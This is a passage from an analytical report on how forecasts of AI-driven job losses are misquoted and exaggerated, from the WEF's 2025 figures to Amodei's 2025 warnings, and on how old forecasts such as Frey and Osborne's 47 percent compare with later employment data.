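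The Forum had also attributed earlier totals to technology. In 2018 it linked both the 75 million and the 133 million to the changing division of labour between humans and machines, and in its headline credited a "Robot Revolution" with 58 million net new jobs. A journalist who remembered that edition could easily have assumed that the 2025 totals also covered only the effects of technology. But the first paragraph of the 2025 press release listed technology, demography, geopolitics and economic pressures as the causes, so the mistake was avoidable.

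### Whether a net gain hides the losses

Even a correctly reported net gain can be too reassuring, because the people who lose their jobs often do not get the new ones. In 2025, for example, the Forum expected the largest losses among clerical and secretarial workers, including cashiers and administrative assistants, and the largest gains among farmworkers, delivery drivers and construction workers. In the total, a new farm job in India cancels out a bank clerk's lost job in Germany, although the clerk gains little from it.

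The Forum described the same mismatch in the first edition, in 2016. It wrote that growth would come mostly from small, highly skilled job families that could not absorb the losses elsewhere. It calculated that women would lose five jobs for every one they gained, compared with three for men, because women held few of the jobs in growing fields such as computing and engineering.

Retraining would help some workers change jobs. The Forum estimated in 2025 that 59 of every 100 workers worldwide would need training by 2030. Employers expected to train 29 of them in their current roles and another 19 for different roles in the same organisation. The other 11 were unlikely to get the training they needed. The Forum equates this group to more than 120 million workers at medium-term risk of redundancy, a separate figure from the 92 million jobs it expects to be displaced. The 120 million are workers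 whose prospects suffer because nobody trains them, whether or not their present job disappears, so reporting them as job losses would be another distortion.

These figures also rest on what employers said they planned to do, and companies may train fewer people than they intend to. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use the net figure alone as reassurance, but it doesn't justify leaving out the new jobs. Without them, a reader can't tell whether displaced workers would be looking for work in a growing or shrinking job market. The net figure shows the change in the total number of jobs, while the gross figures show how many people may have to change jobs. A report on the forecast should include both, and preferably the occupations gaining and losing jobs.

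A correct one-sentence version of the 2025 result is: "From a survey of about 1,000 mostly large employers, the World Economic Forum estimates that economic, demographic, environmental and technological changes will create 170 million jobs and displace 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million in the occupations it covers, with AI and information processing accounting for 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of those displaced."

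## Finding who changed the meaning, and what prevents it

The World Economic Forum's 2025 figures changed several times before they reached readers. The Forum presented a net gain as "New Job Opportunities", CNN left out the totals, and My First Paycheck reported a share of employers as a share of jobs. A reader can usually find who made each change by comparing the documents in the order they appeared.

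### Lining up the documents by date

A reader can trace a change in meaning by starting with the report, then adding its press release, the first news story, later repeats and any speeches. For each document, the reader can record the same six items as for McKinsey's 800 million, plus the verb ("could", "may" or "will"). The change began in the first document that differs from the report. Later writers may have copied it without knowing.

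For example, the OECD's own policy brief introduced the idea that its 14 percent figure meant possible job losses, using the phrase "may be lost". A headline in Robotics and Automation News changed that possibility into a certainty with "will end".

Publication dates show only who could have copied whom. The Recycler and People Matters, for example, both worked from the Forum's press release, so the writers may never have seen each other's articles. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct figure. GZERO Media almost certainly took its McKinsey "quotation" from Axios or a reprint, because the quotation includes the word "jobless", which was the Axios reporter's and not McKinsey's.

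Headlines need a separate entry, since the reporter often doesn't write them. Speeches and interviews need a recording or transcript, because otherwise the chain starts with somebody else's paraphrase.

Most changes in meaning may plausibly begin in one of three ways: journalists make careful findings sound stronger, publishers design figures to be widely repeated, or executives and campaigners choose the figure that suits them.

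### Journalists and careful work

Journalists write quickly and compete for readers, and a caveat makes a story less striking. Leslie Willcocks, a professor at the London School of Economics, blamed the media in a 2019 post on an LSE blog. He listed what Frey and Osborne admit they left out, including the speed of change and the number of jobs lost or created, and wrote that these omissions are "all but factored out in media representations of the findings". His later journal article, *Robo-Apocalypse cancelled?* (2020), concludes that claims of net job loss are exaggerated.

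Willcocks, an academic, criticised the media but gave no count of articles, and his own blog post makes the same kinds of change. He wrote that 9 percent of jobs in OECD countries "would become highly automated within a decade", but Arntz and colleagues had estimated how many jobs could be automated, not how many employers would automate by a given date. He also gave 0.98 million jobs replaced and 1.74 million created as the Forum's 2018 result, but those numbers cover only the surveyed companies.

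Dries, Luyckx and Rogiers provide better evidence in *Imagining the (Distant) Future of Work*, an analysis of 485 Belgian press articles from 2015 to 2021. Commentators who discussed job destruction almost always cited Frey and Osborne, and typically reduced the study to one line, that 47 percent of jobs are at high risk "in the next 10 to 20 years". This omits the words "perhaps" and "unspecified", which qualified the timeframe. The people who shortened it were often experts giving interviews or writing opinion pieces, so reporters weren't always at fault. Dries and colleagues also leave out the qualification when they give Frey and Osborne's timeframe as "10 to 20 years".

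The same researchers compared how different groups talk about the future of work. Economists and technologists mostly didn't believe in mass job destruction. Economists expected workers to retrain, and technologists expected AI to assist workers. A third group, "Authors/Journalists", did believe in mass job destruction. That group includes the historian Philipp Blom and the anthropologist David Graeber, who appeared as book authors, so the finding doesn't show that news reporters are gloomier than economists.

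The researchers also surveyed 570 people. *Can we predict the future of work?*, a summary by one author's university, Esade, reports that technologists, economists and writers had very different expectations and agreed only that the other groups were wrong. The summary describes the respondents as "570 experts", although the sample included a group the researchers call "Engaged Citizens". Checking even a short university summary against its paper can reveal a change in how the respondents are described.

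Older studies found that news coverage was not mostly negative, which is evidence against the idea that journalists routinely make forecasts more frightening. *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) examined 1,039 articles about AI and automation published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020, and found more optimism than pessimism overall. *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) examined 1,176 news items in Austria from 1991 to 2018 and found that about 44 percent were positive and 17 percent negative. Dries and colleagues also found no clear bias towards bad news in Belgium.

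However, these averages cover all kinds of stories, including ones about surgical robots and algorithms in sport. In articles about work, Cools and colleagues often found what they call the "Frankenstein's monster" frame, in which AI takes over or eliminates jobs. Brantner and Saurwein found that job loss was the second most commonly mentioned risk, after the technology's own shortcomings, though only about 9 percent of all items mentioned it.

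Tone is also a poor measure of accuracy. Cools and colleagues include among their positive frames stories in which people no longer need to work because machines do everything. An article that misreported an estimate of automation potential as the end of work could therefore count as positive. All three studies also end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the past four years. Still, they are evidence against the idea that newspapers turn everything about automation into bad news.

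### Publishers and numbers that travel

Publishers choose the title and main chart and write the press release before any journalist is involved. McKinsey highlighted its fastest scenario and left the slowest out of its charts, and the Forum put 78 million in a headline. A consultancy may also gain clients from a widely quoted report. White, Saleem and colleagues studied reports about skills and found that global consulting firms cited their own work at higher rates than other organisations in the study did. They suggest that these firms may use reports as marketing tools. The study didn't cover job forecasts, but the firms' incentive would be the same.

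Some publishers' numbers do spread widely. Media Cloud's *How the US Media Covers the Future of Work*, commissioned by the Ford Foundation, draws on 30,167 stories from 2018. Less than 2 percent had "robots" and "jobs" in the same sentence as "take", "steal" or "destroy". The true share of stories about job losses must be higher, because the search missed words such as "replace". Yet the items that other media linked to most often were mainly about automation and jobs. McKinsey's own page about *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* came first, and the top ten also included a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated by 2020.

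Publishers also influence what readers think the problem is. *Constructing the 'Future of Work'* (Schlögl, Weiss and Prainsack, 2021) coded 195 policy documents that government agencies, international organisations, think tanks and consulting firms published between 2013 and 2018. In the dominant account, technology was a prime cause of labour-market problems, and individual workers should solve them by learning new skills. This may help explain why writers credit AI with changes that have many causes. But the study coded problems and recommendations, not numbers, so it can't show whether publishers changed what a figure meant.

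A 2026 review by an advocacy group, TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, puts much of the blame on the research behind the numbers. TechEquity read 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cite most widely and sorted them by conclusion:

| Conclusion, as TechEquity describes it | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement | 13 |
| It is unclear whether, when or how AI will displace jobs | 13 |
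| New jobs and opportunities will offset any displacement | 2 |

More than half of the studies in the first group used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. TechEquity considers the uncertain studies more rigorous and says they "don't make headlines". That claim is doubtful because TechEquity chose all 28 studies for being widely cited, so the uncertain ones must have had plenty of attention too. To show that alarming studies get more attention, TechEquity would need to compare how often the media cited each study.

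The first row may also contain the change that this kind of review should catch. Asking a model which tasks AI could do measures only exposure. If some of the 13 studies don't also estimate what employers will do, TechEquity has counted exposure as job loss. TechEquity also has a message to promote, and tells workers that in many cases they are losing "to a story being told about a machine".

The evidence shows that publishers have a motive to make figures memorable and that their choices affect what others repeat. It doesn't prove that they design numbers to mislead. McKinsey took several steps to prevent people from misreading its 800 million figure, and a popular number may spread because people find it interesting.

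### Speakers who choose what suits them

A speaker can mislead an audience by quoting a forecast accurately but selectively. The Forum forecasts 92 million jobs displaced and 170 million created, so a speaker can quote only the first figure to alarm people or only the second to reassure them.

Dries and colleagues saw this kind of selection in Belgium, where commentators often cited studies that they thought debunked their opponents' studies. In 2018 Fons Leroy, who ran the Flemish public employment service, told the magazine Humo that the "mostly American" forecasts "have since been debunked" because they confused tasks with jobs. The difference between tasks and jobs is a real problem for Frey and Osborne's method, but "debunked" is too strong, since the lower estimates have serious problems too.

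People from the technology industry have more chances than most to make such choices. Technology experts appeared in 38 percent of the Belgian articles, economists in 20 percent and policymakers in 9 percent. In the American stories from 2018, nearly half of the 20 most-mentioned people were current or former technology chief executives, and the rest were politicians.

Each explanation fits some of the cases. McKinsey emphasized the upper bound, reporters changed "could" to "will", and speakers on both sides quote only the studies they like. But none of these researchers compared a large sample of job forecasts with the press releases and news coverage about them, so there is no good estimate of how much each group contributes to the distortion.

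### What Amodei said in 2025

Executives can also supply the number themselves. In the best-known example, a May 2025 interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

This is the closest thing to an exact statement, but it is the reporters' paraphrase. The article doesn't quote Amodei directly on either figure and includes no calculation. It's also unclear whether the one to five years applies to the lost jobs or only to unemployment. "Bloodbath" comes from the headline and the reporters' own text. Amodei's nearest direct quotation describes a future where AI has cured cancer, the economy grows at 10 percent a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios calls this "one very possible scenario".

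Some of the changes came within hours. Morris (2025), writing for Fortune, kept "could" and "entry-level white-collar", but gave only the upper unemployment figure, 20 percent, and said Amodei was warning readers that their fears were "absolutely correct". TechRadar's *Are white-collar jobs at risk from AI?* also gave only the upper figure, and called the "job apocalypse" imminent where the Axios reporters had written "possible". A year later, *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, said Amodei had asserted that half of these jobs would no longer exist within five years.

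Other writers changed which jobs Amodei meant. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal article, dropped "white-collar". Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, dropped both "half" and "entry-level". According to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous". Amodei hadn't said that in the Axios interview. Either Huang or the newspaper could have changed the claim.

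To see how much these words matter, suppose an economy has 100 million jobs, of which 40 million are white-collar and 20 million are entry-level, with 8 million in both groups.

| Version of the claim | Source | Jobs in the invented economy |
|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Axios | 4 million |
| Half of entry-level jobs | 凤凰网科技 | 10 million |
| All white-collar jobs | Mousicos | 40 million |
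| Half of all jobs | The News International | 50 million |

The figure in the last version is more than twelve times the figure in the first. Showing that 60 million of the 100 million jobs had survived would refute the last version but wouldn't help us judge the first.

### The softer tone of 2026

By mid-2026 several executives sounded more optimistic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, had said in February that white-collar tasks would "be fully automated by AI within the next 12 to 18 months". In June, Mousicos reports, Suleyman said he expected AI to help people complete tasks, not replace their roles. This was partly a fair correction, since his original remark was about tasks, but helping with a task is much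 less than fully automating it.

Amodei changed his position less than the headlines suggested. In May, on stage with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He linked this to the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total demand for it. In *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented this as a new narrative, but also reported Amodei's caveat that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

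The optimistic version also assumes that customers will buy more. If each worker produces ten times as much, employment stays the same only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, half the workers are enough. In his remark, Amodei described how jobs could survive without forecasting that they would.

In June Amodei returned to the warning, writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Yet Mousicos's article that month ran under a headline that AI leaders "Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'". The headline fits Altman's admission better than what Amodei wrote.

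A month later, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market yet and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, called this a rebuttal of Amodei. But the two forecasts covered different periods, since Amodei's 2025 warning extended as far as 2030. McCrory also noted weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs.

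### Sincerity, marketing and political caution

Amodei told Axios that AI companies have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on revenue from AI use, which he said was against his own economic interest. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith calls the industry's warnings an odd marketing pitch that seemed to reflect the companies' "honest expectations".

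Critics call this "doom marketing", because a warning that AI can do the work of junior lawyers and analysts also advertises it to the firms that employ them. Axios noted that Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting what Anthropic's products could do. The suspicion is reasonable, but an executive can believe a warning and also profit from it. The proposed tax is some evidence of sincerity, though it is easy to propose a tax.

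The softer tone has rival explanations too. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei either changed his mind on new evidence or found the old message too damaging while Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced uncertain regulation. The reason given in Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026) is that apocalyptic forecasts no longer help business. 华尔街见闻 adds plans to go public, growing hostility to AI, and employment data that showed no collapse. The MIT economist David Autor, whom 凤凰网科技 quotes, thinks executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as expected and that predicting economic ruin is bad for sales.

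Altman admitted a specific error, which fits a real change of mind, although it was also convenient. Commercial or political caution alone doesn't easily explain why Amodei returned to his warning within about a month. Caution may also have affected what executives said publicly in 2025, since Axios reported that other AI executives had expressed similar fears in private. If so, those public statements made the industry look less worried than it was.

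Other businesses have also changed what they say about AI and jobs to suit the circumstances. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in 2025 that AI would shrink the company's workforce over the next few years, but in February 2026 he talked about AI's potential to create jobs. Amazon said that 16,000 job cuts between the two statements had nothing to do with AI. In May 2026 Meta began laying off 8,000 people. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that AI should in theory lead to more jobs if companies used it mainly to make people more productive.

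Think tanks and trade groups that depend on industry money also have an interest in reassuring people, because alarm about jobs can lead to taxes, regulation and lost customers. This is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't prove the figures are wrong.

Reassuring numbers can change just as alarming ones do. The payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs studied employment at companies that spend heavily on AI. 凤凰网科技 reported that employment at these companies grew about 10 percent faster than at similar companies without AI, while 华尔街见闻 reported that it grew 10.2 percent. These are different claims. If employment at the comparison companies grew 5 percent, "10 percent faster" could mean 5.5 percent growth, or 15 percent if the writer meant percentage points. Whichever report is right, AI may not have caused the growth, because growing companies may have more money to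 spend on AI.

### What research on health news found

The best evidence on where changes begin comes from medicine. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the research papers they described and 668 resulting news stories. The study counted any claim stronger than the paper's as an exaggeration.

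Between 33 and 40 percent of the relevant press releases were already exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. News stories usually followed them:

| Type of claim | Stories exaggerated after an exaggerated press release | Stories exaggerated after one that was not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58 percent | 17 percent |
| One thing causes another | 81 percent | 18 percent |
| Results from animals or cells apply to people | 86 percent | 10 percent |

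Multiplying the rates for causal claims by the number of stories gives a rough idea of who was responsible:

0.81 × 92 stories = about 75 exaggerated stories after an exaggerated press release
0.18 × 169 stories = about 30 exaggerated stories after one that was not

About seven in ten of the exaggerated stories therefore followed an exaggerated press release. In the other three in ten, the exaggeration must have come from somewhere else, such as the journalist or an interview. Even when the press release was exaggerated, it may not have been the cause, because a scientist might have made the same exaggerated claim to both the press office and reporters.

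Exaggeration seemed to gain the universities very little extra news coverage. News outlets covered 57 percent of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues also found no sign that caveats reduced coverage.

Press offices may have responded to the criticism from Sumner and colleagues. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases with overstatements fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after the criticism was published. The samples were small, so this could be natural fluctuation, and the drop in exaggerated news was not statistically significant.

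Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested the remedy in a trial with nine British press offices (*Claims of causality in health news*, 2019). They randomly assigned 312 press releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for a study that had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant change of wording. The press offices could reject any suggestion.

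The effect was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 percent of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the claims, and in 52 percent when they had not. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial probably underestimates the effect of careful wording, because most of the control releases were already carefully worded and press offices adopted only 35 of the 59 suggested corrections to main claims.

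When Adams and colleagues grouped the press releases by their final wording, the gap in headlines was much larger, at 60 percent versus 32 percent. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the carefully worded releases may have differed in other ways. For press officers worried about losing coverage, the most useful result is that correcting the claims didn't reduce it. News outlets picked up 55 percent of the releases in both randomised groups.

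### What carries over to job forecasts

Reporters who cover job forecasts also rely on press releases, as The Recycler and People Matters did, so the wording of a press release probably matters here too. A release that says "could displace" will probably get about as much coverage as one that says "will destroy". None of these studies tested either point on job forecasts.

The result could be different for forecasts of job losses. University press offices describe peer-reviewed papers, whereas a bank or consultancy often writes both the report and the press release. If the report itself uses "individuals" for full-time equivalents, a press release that matches it accurately will repeat the mistake. The health researchers studied causal claims, advice and animal experiments, and didn't test whether readers or reporters distinguish "exposed" jobs from "lost" ones.

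Adams and colleagues also collected stories for 28 days after each press release, whereas the 47 percent and 800 million figures circulated for years, and some of the worst versions appeared long after the first reports. Careful wording in a press release might improve the first week's stories without affecting a speech two years later. And when a claim starts as an executive's remark in an interview, there may be no press release to correct.

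A trial could answer some of these questions. Researchers could ask banks, consultancies and international organisations to let them randomise two versions of each press release. One version would use the usual wording, and the other would put the unit, the horizon and a statement of what the number excludes beside the headline number. The researchers would then check news stories after a month and again after two years. Until someone does this, the rules below are sensible but unproven precautions.

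### Working rules

For report authors:

1. Put the unit, scenario and date in the same sentence as the number, including in the abstract and press release.
2. Say next to the number what it doesn't count. "This is not a forecast of job losses" belongs in the first paragraph, not on page 38.
3. Lead with the central estimate and give the whole range. If you estimated both jobs displaced and jobs created, print both.
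4. Use one word for each quantity throughout, and check the headline and chart labels against the main table.
5. When someone misstates the figure, publish a replacement sentence that an editor can paste in.

For journalists:

1. Find the number in the report before writing, and read the footnote.
2. Keep the original verb, the date and every word that limits which jobs it covers.
3. Don't turn exposed jobs into lost jobs, or displaced jobs into a net loss.
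4. Check the headline separately, and ask for a correction if it claims more than the story.
5. Ask executives which jobs they mean, by when, and whether they have subtracted new ones. Quote their answer, and mark a paraphrase as a paraphrase.
6. Tell readers what the speaker stands to gain, whether the forecast is alarming or reassuring.

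## Scoring old forecasts against what happened

People can distort a forecast again years later, when they judge whether it came true. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that machines might be able to take over 47 percent of US jobs. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, announced that the predicted job losses hadn't happened. ITIF's *Oops* describes the 2013 result as an estimate that 47 percent of US jobs "would likely be eliminated by technology" over 20 years. But Frey and Osborne hadn't predicted how many jobs would be lost, and only nine of the 20 years had passed.

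### Five steps for scoring a forecast

1. Fix the original claim. Score what the source states, and ignore every later version, including the one its critics use.
2. Check that the horizon has passed. If the authors gave a range of dates, the forecast fails only after the last one.
3. Check the conditions. If a scenario assumes fast adoption and employers adopt slowly, the scenario hasn't failed, because it never applied.
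4. Choose a benchmark, meaning a simpler forecast that somebody could have made at the same time. "Every occupation will keep growing at its past rate" is one example. A forecast that does no better than its benchmark has added nothing, even if it turns out to be accurate.
5. Score the ranking of occupations separately from the total.

A forecaster can rank occupations correctly and still be badly wrong about total employment, so the two should be scored separately. Suppose someone expects employment to fall by 40 percent among typists and 20 percent among drivers, and to stay level among nurses. Employment then falls by 10 percent among typists, and rises by 5 percent among drivers and 20 percent among nurses. The ranking is perfect, but if the three occupations are the same size, the forecaster expected total employment to fall by 20 percent and it rose by 5 percent. A training agency could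 have used the ranking to choose which occupations to train people for, but a finance ministry that used the predicted total to budget for unemployment benefits would have set aside far too much.

Some forecasts can't be scored at all, because they have no date or because nobody records the thing they describe.

### Whether the 47 percent was wrong

Frey and Osborne claimed that 47 percent of US jobs were in occupations that machines could take over in "perhaps a decade or two". Two decades from publication in 2013 end in 2033. Handel (2022), writing for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts from 2010, the year of the underlying data, and gives the end as 2030. By either count, the two decades have not yet passed.

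Even in 2033, employment figures won't show whether the total was right, because it is an estimate of technical potential. To score it, someone would have to check whether machines could do all the tasks in each high-risk occupation. None of the tests below does this.

The ranking of occupations by risk is easier to test, although Coelli and Borland point out that Frey and Osborne also wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition of employment". Still, if machines can replace cashiers sooner than nurses, employment should grow more slowly among cashiers, other things being equal, so it is fair to ask whether the high-risk occupations have done worse.

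### Whether high-risk occupations grew more slowly

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with the change in employment in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving more weight to larger occupations. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest. If risk made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 15 percent of the time.

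The probabilities themselves gave stronger evidence than the 0.7 cut-off. On average, an occupation with a probability of 0 grew by about 13 percent, and one with a probability of 1 by about 6 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. So the ranking contained some information about which occupations would grow faster.

They then compared it with a benchmark that economists have commonly used since 2003, which sorts jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent between 2013 and 2018, while the other three groups grew by 11 to 12 percent.

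| Used to explain growth from 2013 to 2018 | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 2.4 percent |
| The older routine and manual categories | 8.2 percent |
| Both together | 8.4 percent |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities added almost no information beyond the older job categories. The two overlap heavily, since 81 percent of routine cognitive jobs were at high risk by Frey and Osborne's measure, compared with 12 percent of jobs for managers, professionals and technicians. Coelli and Borland found much the same when they started from 2010 instead of 2013.

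One of their results partly supports Frey and Osborne's idea that dexterity and work in cramped spaces protect jobs, even though the probabilities don't reflect it. Employment in occupations that require little of either grew about 6 percentage points less than in the middle group. Employment also grew slightly less in the occupations that require the most than in the middle group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

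The test covers only five years of a horizon that may last 20, and a ranking of what machines will eventually do could look poor at the start and better later. The benchmark may also get worse with time, because the older categories describe work that ordinary software can take over, whereas generative AI can write and analyse, which economists class as non-routine work.

The 2022 article by ITIF extends the comparison to the end of 2021. It reports a "negative correlation" of 0.26 between an occupation's risk and "actual job loss". Read literally, this would mean that risky occupations lost fewer jobs, but the next sentence makes clear that they did slightly worse. The correlation must therefore be −0.26 between risk and job growth. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that the risk scores account for:

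(−0.26)² = 0.068, or about 7 percent

That is weak but not worthless. Occupations grow and shrink for many reasons, including ageing, trade and fashion, so no measure of automation alone should explain most of the variation. The figure is higher than the 2.4 percent that Coelli and Borland found, but ITIF covered a longer period and doesn't state whether it gave large occupations more weight, so the difference doesn't show that the ranking improved.

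Both studies also found exceptions. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF names as the highest-risk occupation, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk occupation, shrank by 8.9 percent. Employment of personal care aides, another high-risk occupation, nearly doubled from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. These examples refute the idea that an occupation with a high risk score is certain to shrink. They are weak evidence about the ranking as a whole, because with hundreds of occupations and a weak correlation, many pairs will be in the wrong order.

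### The OECD's test of its own estimates

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) tested the risk scores behind the OECD's own 14 percent figure against employment from 2012 to 2019 in 38 broad occupations across 21 countries.

On average, employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. Most of the few occupations that shrank, such as clerical support workers and printing workers, were in the riskier half. But food preparation assistants, the occupation with the highest risk, had the second-fastest growth, behind computing professionals.

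"High risk" means different things in the 14 percent and 6 percent figures. The 14 percent is the share of jobs with a probability of automation above 70 percent, while the 6 percent is job growth in the riskier half of all occupations. Writing that "the 14 percent of jobs at high risk grew by 6 percent" would confuse these two groups.

Employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk of automation. The OECD suggests that productivity gains may have raised demand and therefore employment, and it found some signs that productivity grew faster in those countries. Recovery from the financial crisis also raised employment, but the countries that the crisis hit hardest weren't those with the most jobs at risk.

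Job security can also fall while total employment grows. After adjusting for age, the time people had spent in their current job fell by about a month over the seven years for every 10 percentage points of extra risk. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of the highly educated. The employment rate of people with little education held up largely because their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points.

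The OECD concludes that its scores were "good predictors of subsequent employment growth". That is reasonable for the ranking, but the OECD did not compare the scores with a benchmark. The American results show why this matters, because the older categories might have predicted the same slow growth in clerical work. The averages also give small and large occupations equal weight.

### Official projections as a benchmark

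The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year employment projections for each occupation, which forecasters can use as a benchmark. Handel took 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples and compared the bureau's projections for 2008 to 2018 with actual employment.

| Occupation | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers | +30.1 percent | +30.4 percent |
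| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 percent | +49.4 percent |
| Labourers and freight movers | −0.8 percent | +27.5 percent |
| Surgeons (except eye surgeons) | +17.0 percent | −30.0 percent |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 percent | −41.3 percent |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 percent | −50.9 percent |
| All the listed occupations | +7.8 percent | +7.5 percent |
| All US jobs | +10.1 percent | +6.6 percent |

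The total for the listed occupations was almost exactly right, but only because large errors cancelled out. The bureau projected too little growth for the occupations that only robots and AI were likely to threaten, and too much for those that earlier software had already affected. It expected 15.3 million new jobs across the whole economy, but there were 10 million.

Writers on automation were less accurate about the occupations they considered most exposed to the new technology. Employment in these occupations, which included lorry drivers, cleaners and warehouse labourers, grew by 13.9 percent, about twice as fast as employment overall. Handel found no sign of the rapid losses the writers had described.

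Half of telemarketing jobs disappeared in ten years, but the bureau's researchers attributed most of that loss to "do not call" registers and caller ID. They also expected further losses among programmers, mostly because companies were moving the work abroad. A forecast that AI would cut jobs in these occupations would have been right about the direction but probably wrong about the cause, so its success is no reason to trust the same method next time.

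Checking an occupation's size can reveal a bad forecast before the forecast period ends. One writer claimed that tax software was putting "hundreds of thousands" of tax preparers out of work. Handel found that the occupation had never reached 100,000 jobs.

The article also measures how unusual mass losses would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent a decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of the jobs, shrank that fast. Handel's government study is careful and the comparison is informative, but Handel presents it as a test of Frey and Osborne's "forecast of a 47-percent decline in the total number of jobs", which they never made.

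### Which forecasts failed

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Kind of forecast | Example | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-scoring study, total | Frey and Osborne's 47 percent | Up to 2033 | Not yet due, and employment data cannot score it |
| Task-scoring study, ranking | The same study's probabilities | Up to 2033 | Weakly right so far, but no better than older categories |
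| Employer survey | World Economic Forum, 2016, 2018 and 2020 editions | 2020, 2022 and 2025 | Due, but nobody recorded the jobs displaced and created on the same basis |
| Employer survey | World Economic Forum, 2023 and 2025 editions | 2027 and 2030 | Not yet due |
| Consultancy scenario | McKinsey's 400 to 800 million displaced | 2030 | Not yet due, and each figure applies only at its own speed of adoption |
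| Consultancy forecast | Gartner's claim that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated | 2020 | Cannot be scored, because statistics don't isolate AI's effect |
| Official projection | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2008 edition | 2018 | Wrong on total growth, close for the listed occupations together, and wrong for many singly |
| Official projection | Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2019 edition | 2029 | Not yet due |
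| Individual prediction | Warnings in the 1950s and 1960s that computers could cause massive job losses | Mostly undated | Wrong if they meant the 1960s, otherwise impossible to score |
| Individual prediction | Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 view that radiologists' job prospects were poor | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong on the evidence to 2024 |
| Individual prediction | Robots could cut fast-food jobs by 25 to 50 percent | 2030 or so | Not yet due, though jobs rose by 30 percent from 2008 to 2018 |
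| Individual prediction | Dario Amodei's unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | 2026 to 2030 | Not yet due |

The automation warnings of the 1950s and 1960s led to congressional hearings and a presidential commission. Handel recounts that the issue then faded when growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five to ten years. The number of radiologists treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, and by McKinsey's figures employment kept growing until at least 2024. Radiologists' share of all doctors fell slightly, but the decline was gradual and began before 2016.

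A list like this can make the most careful forecasters look the worst. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has clear failures because it publishes a number and a year for every occupation, while Gartner's reassuring forecast has none because no one can check it. Forecasters should get no credit for a clean record if they leave out the date.

### The US labour market in 2026

Unemployment was 4.1 percent in July 2026, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei had said was possible within one to five years. The figure comes from Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), in which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon also notes that the workforce was shrinking. A shrinking workforce can hold the unemployment rate down even when jobs are scarce.

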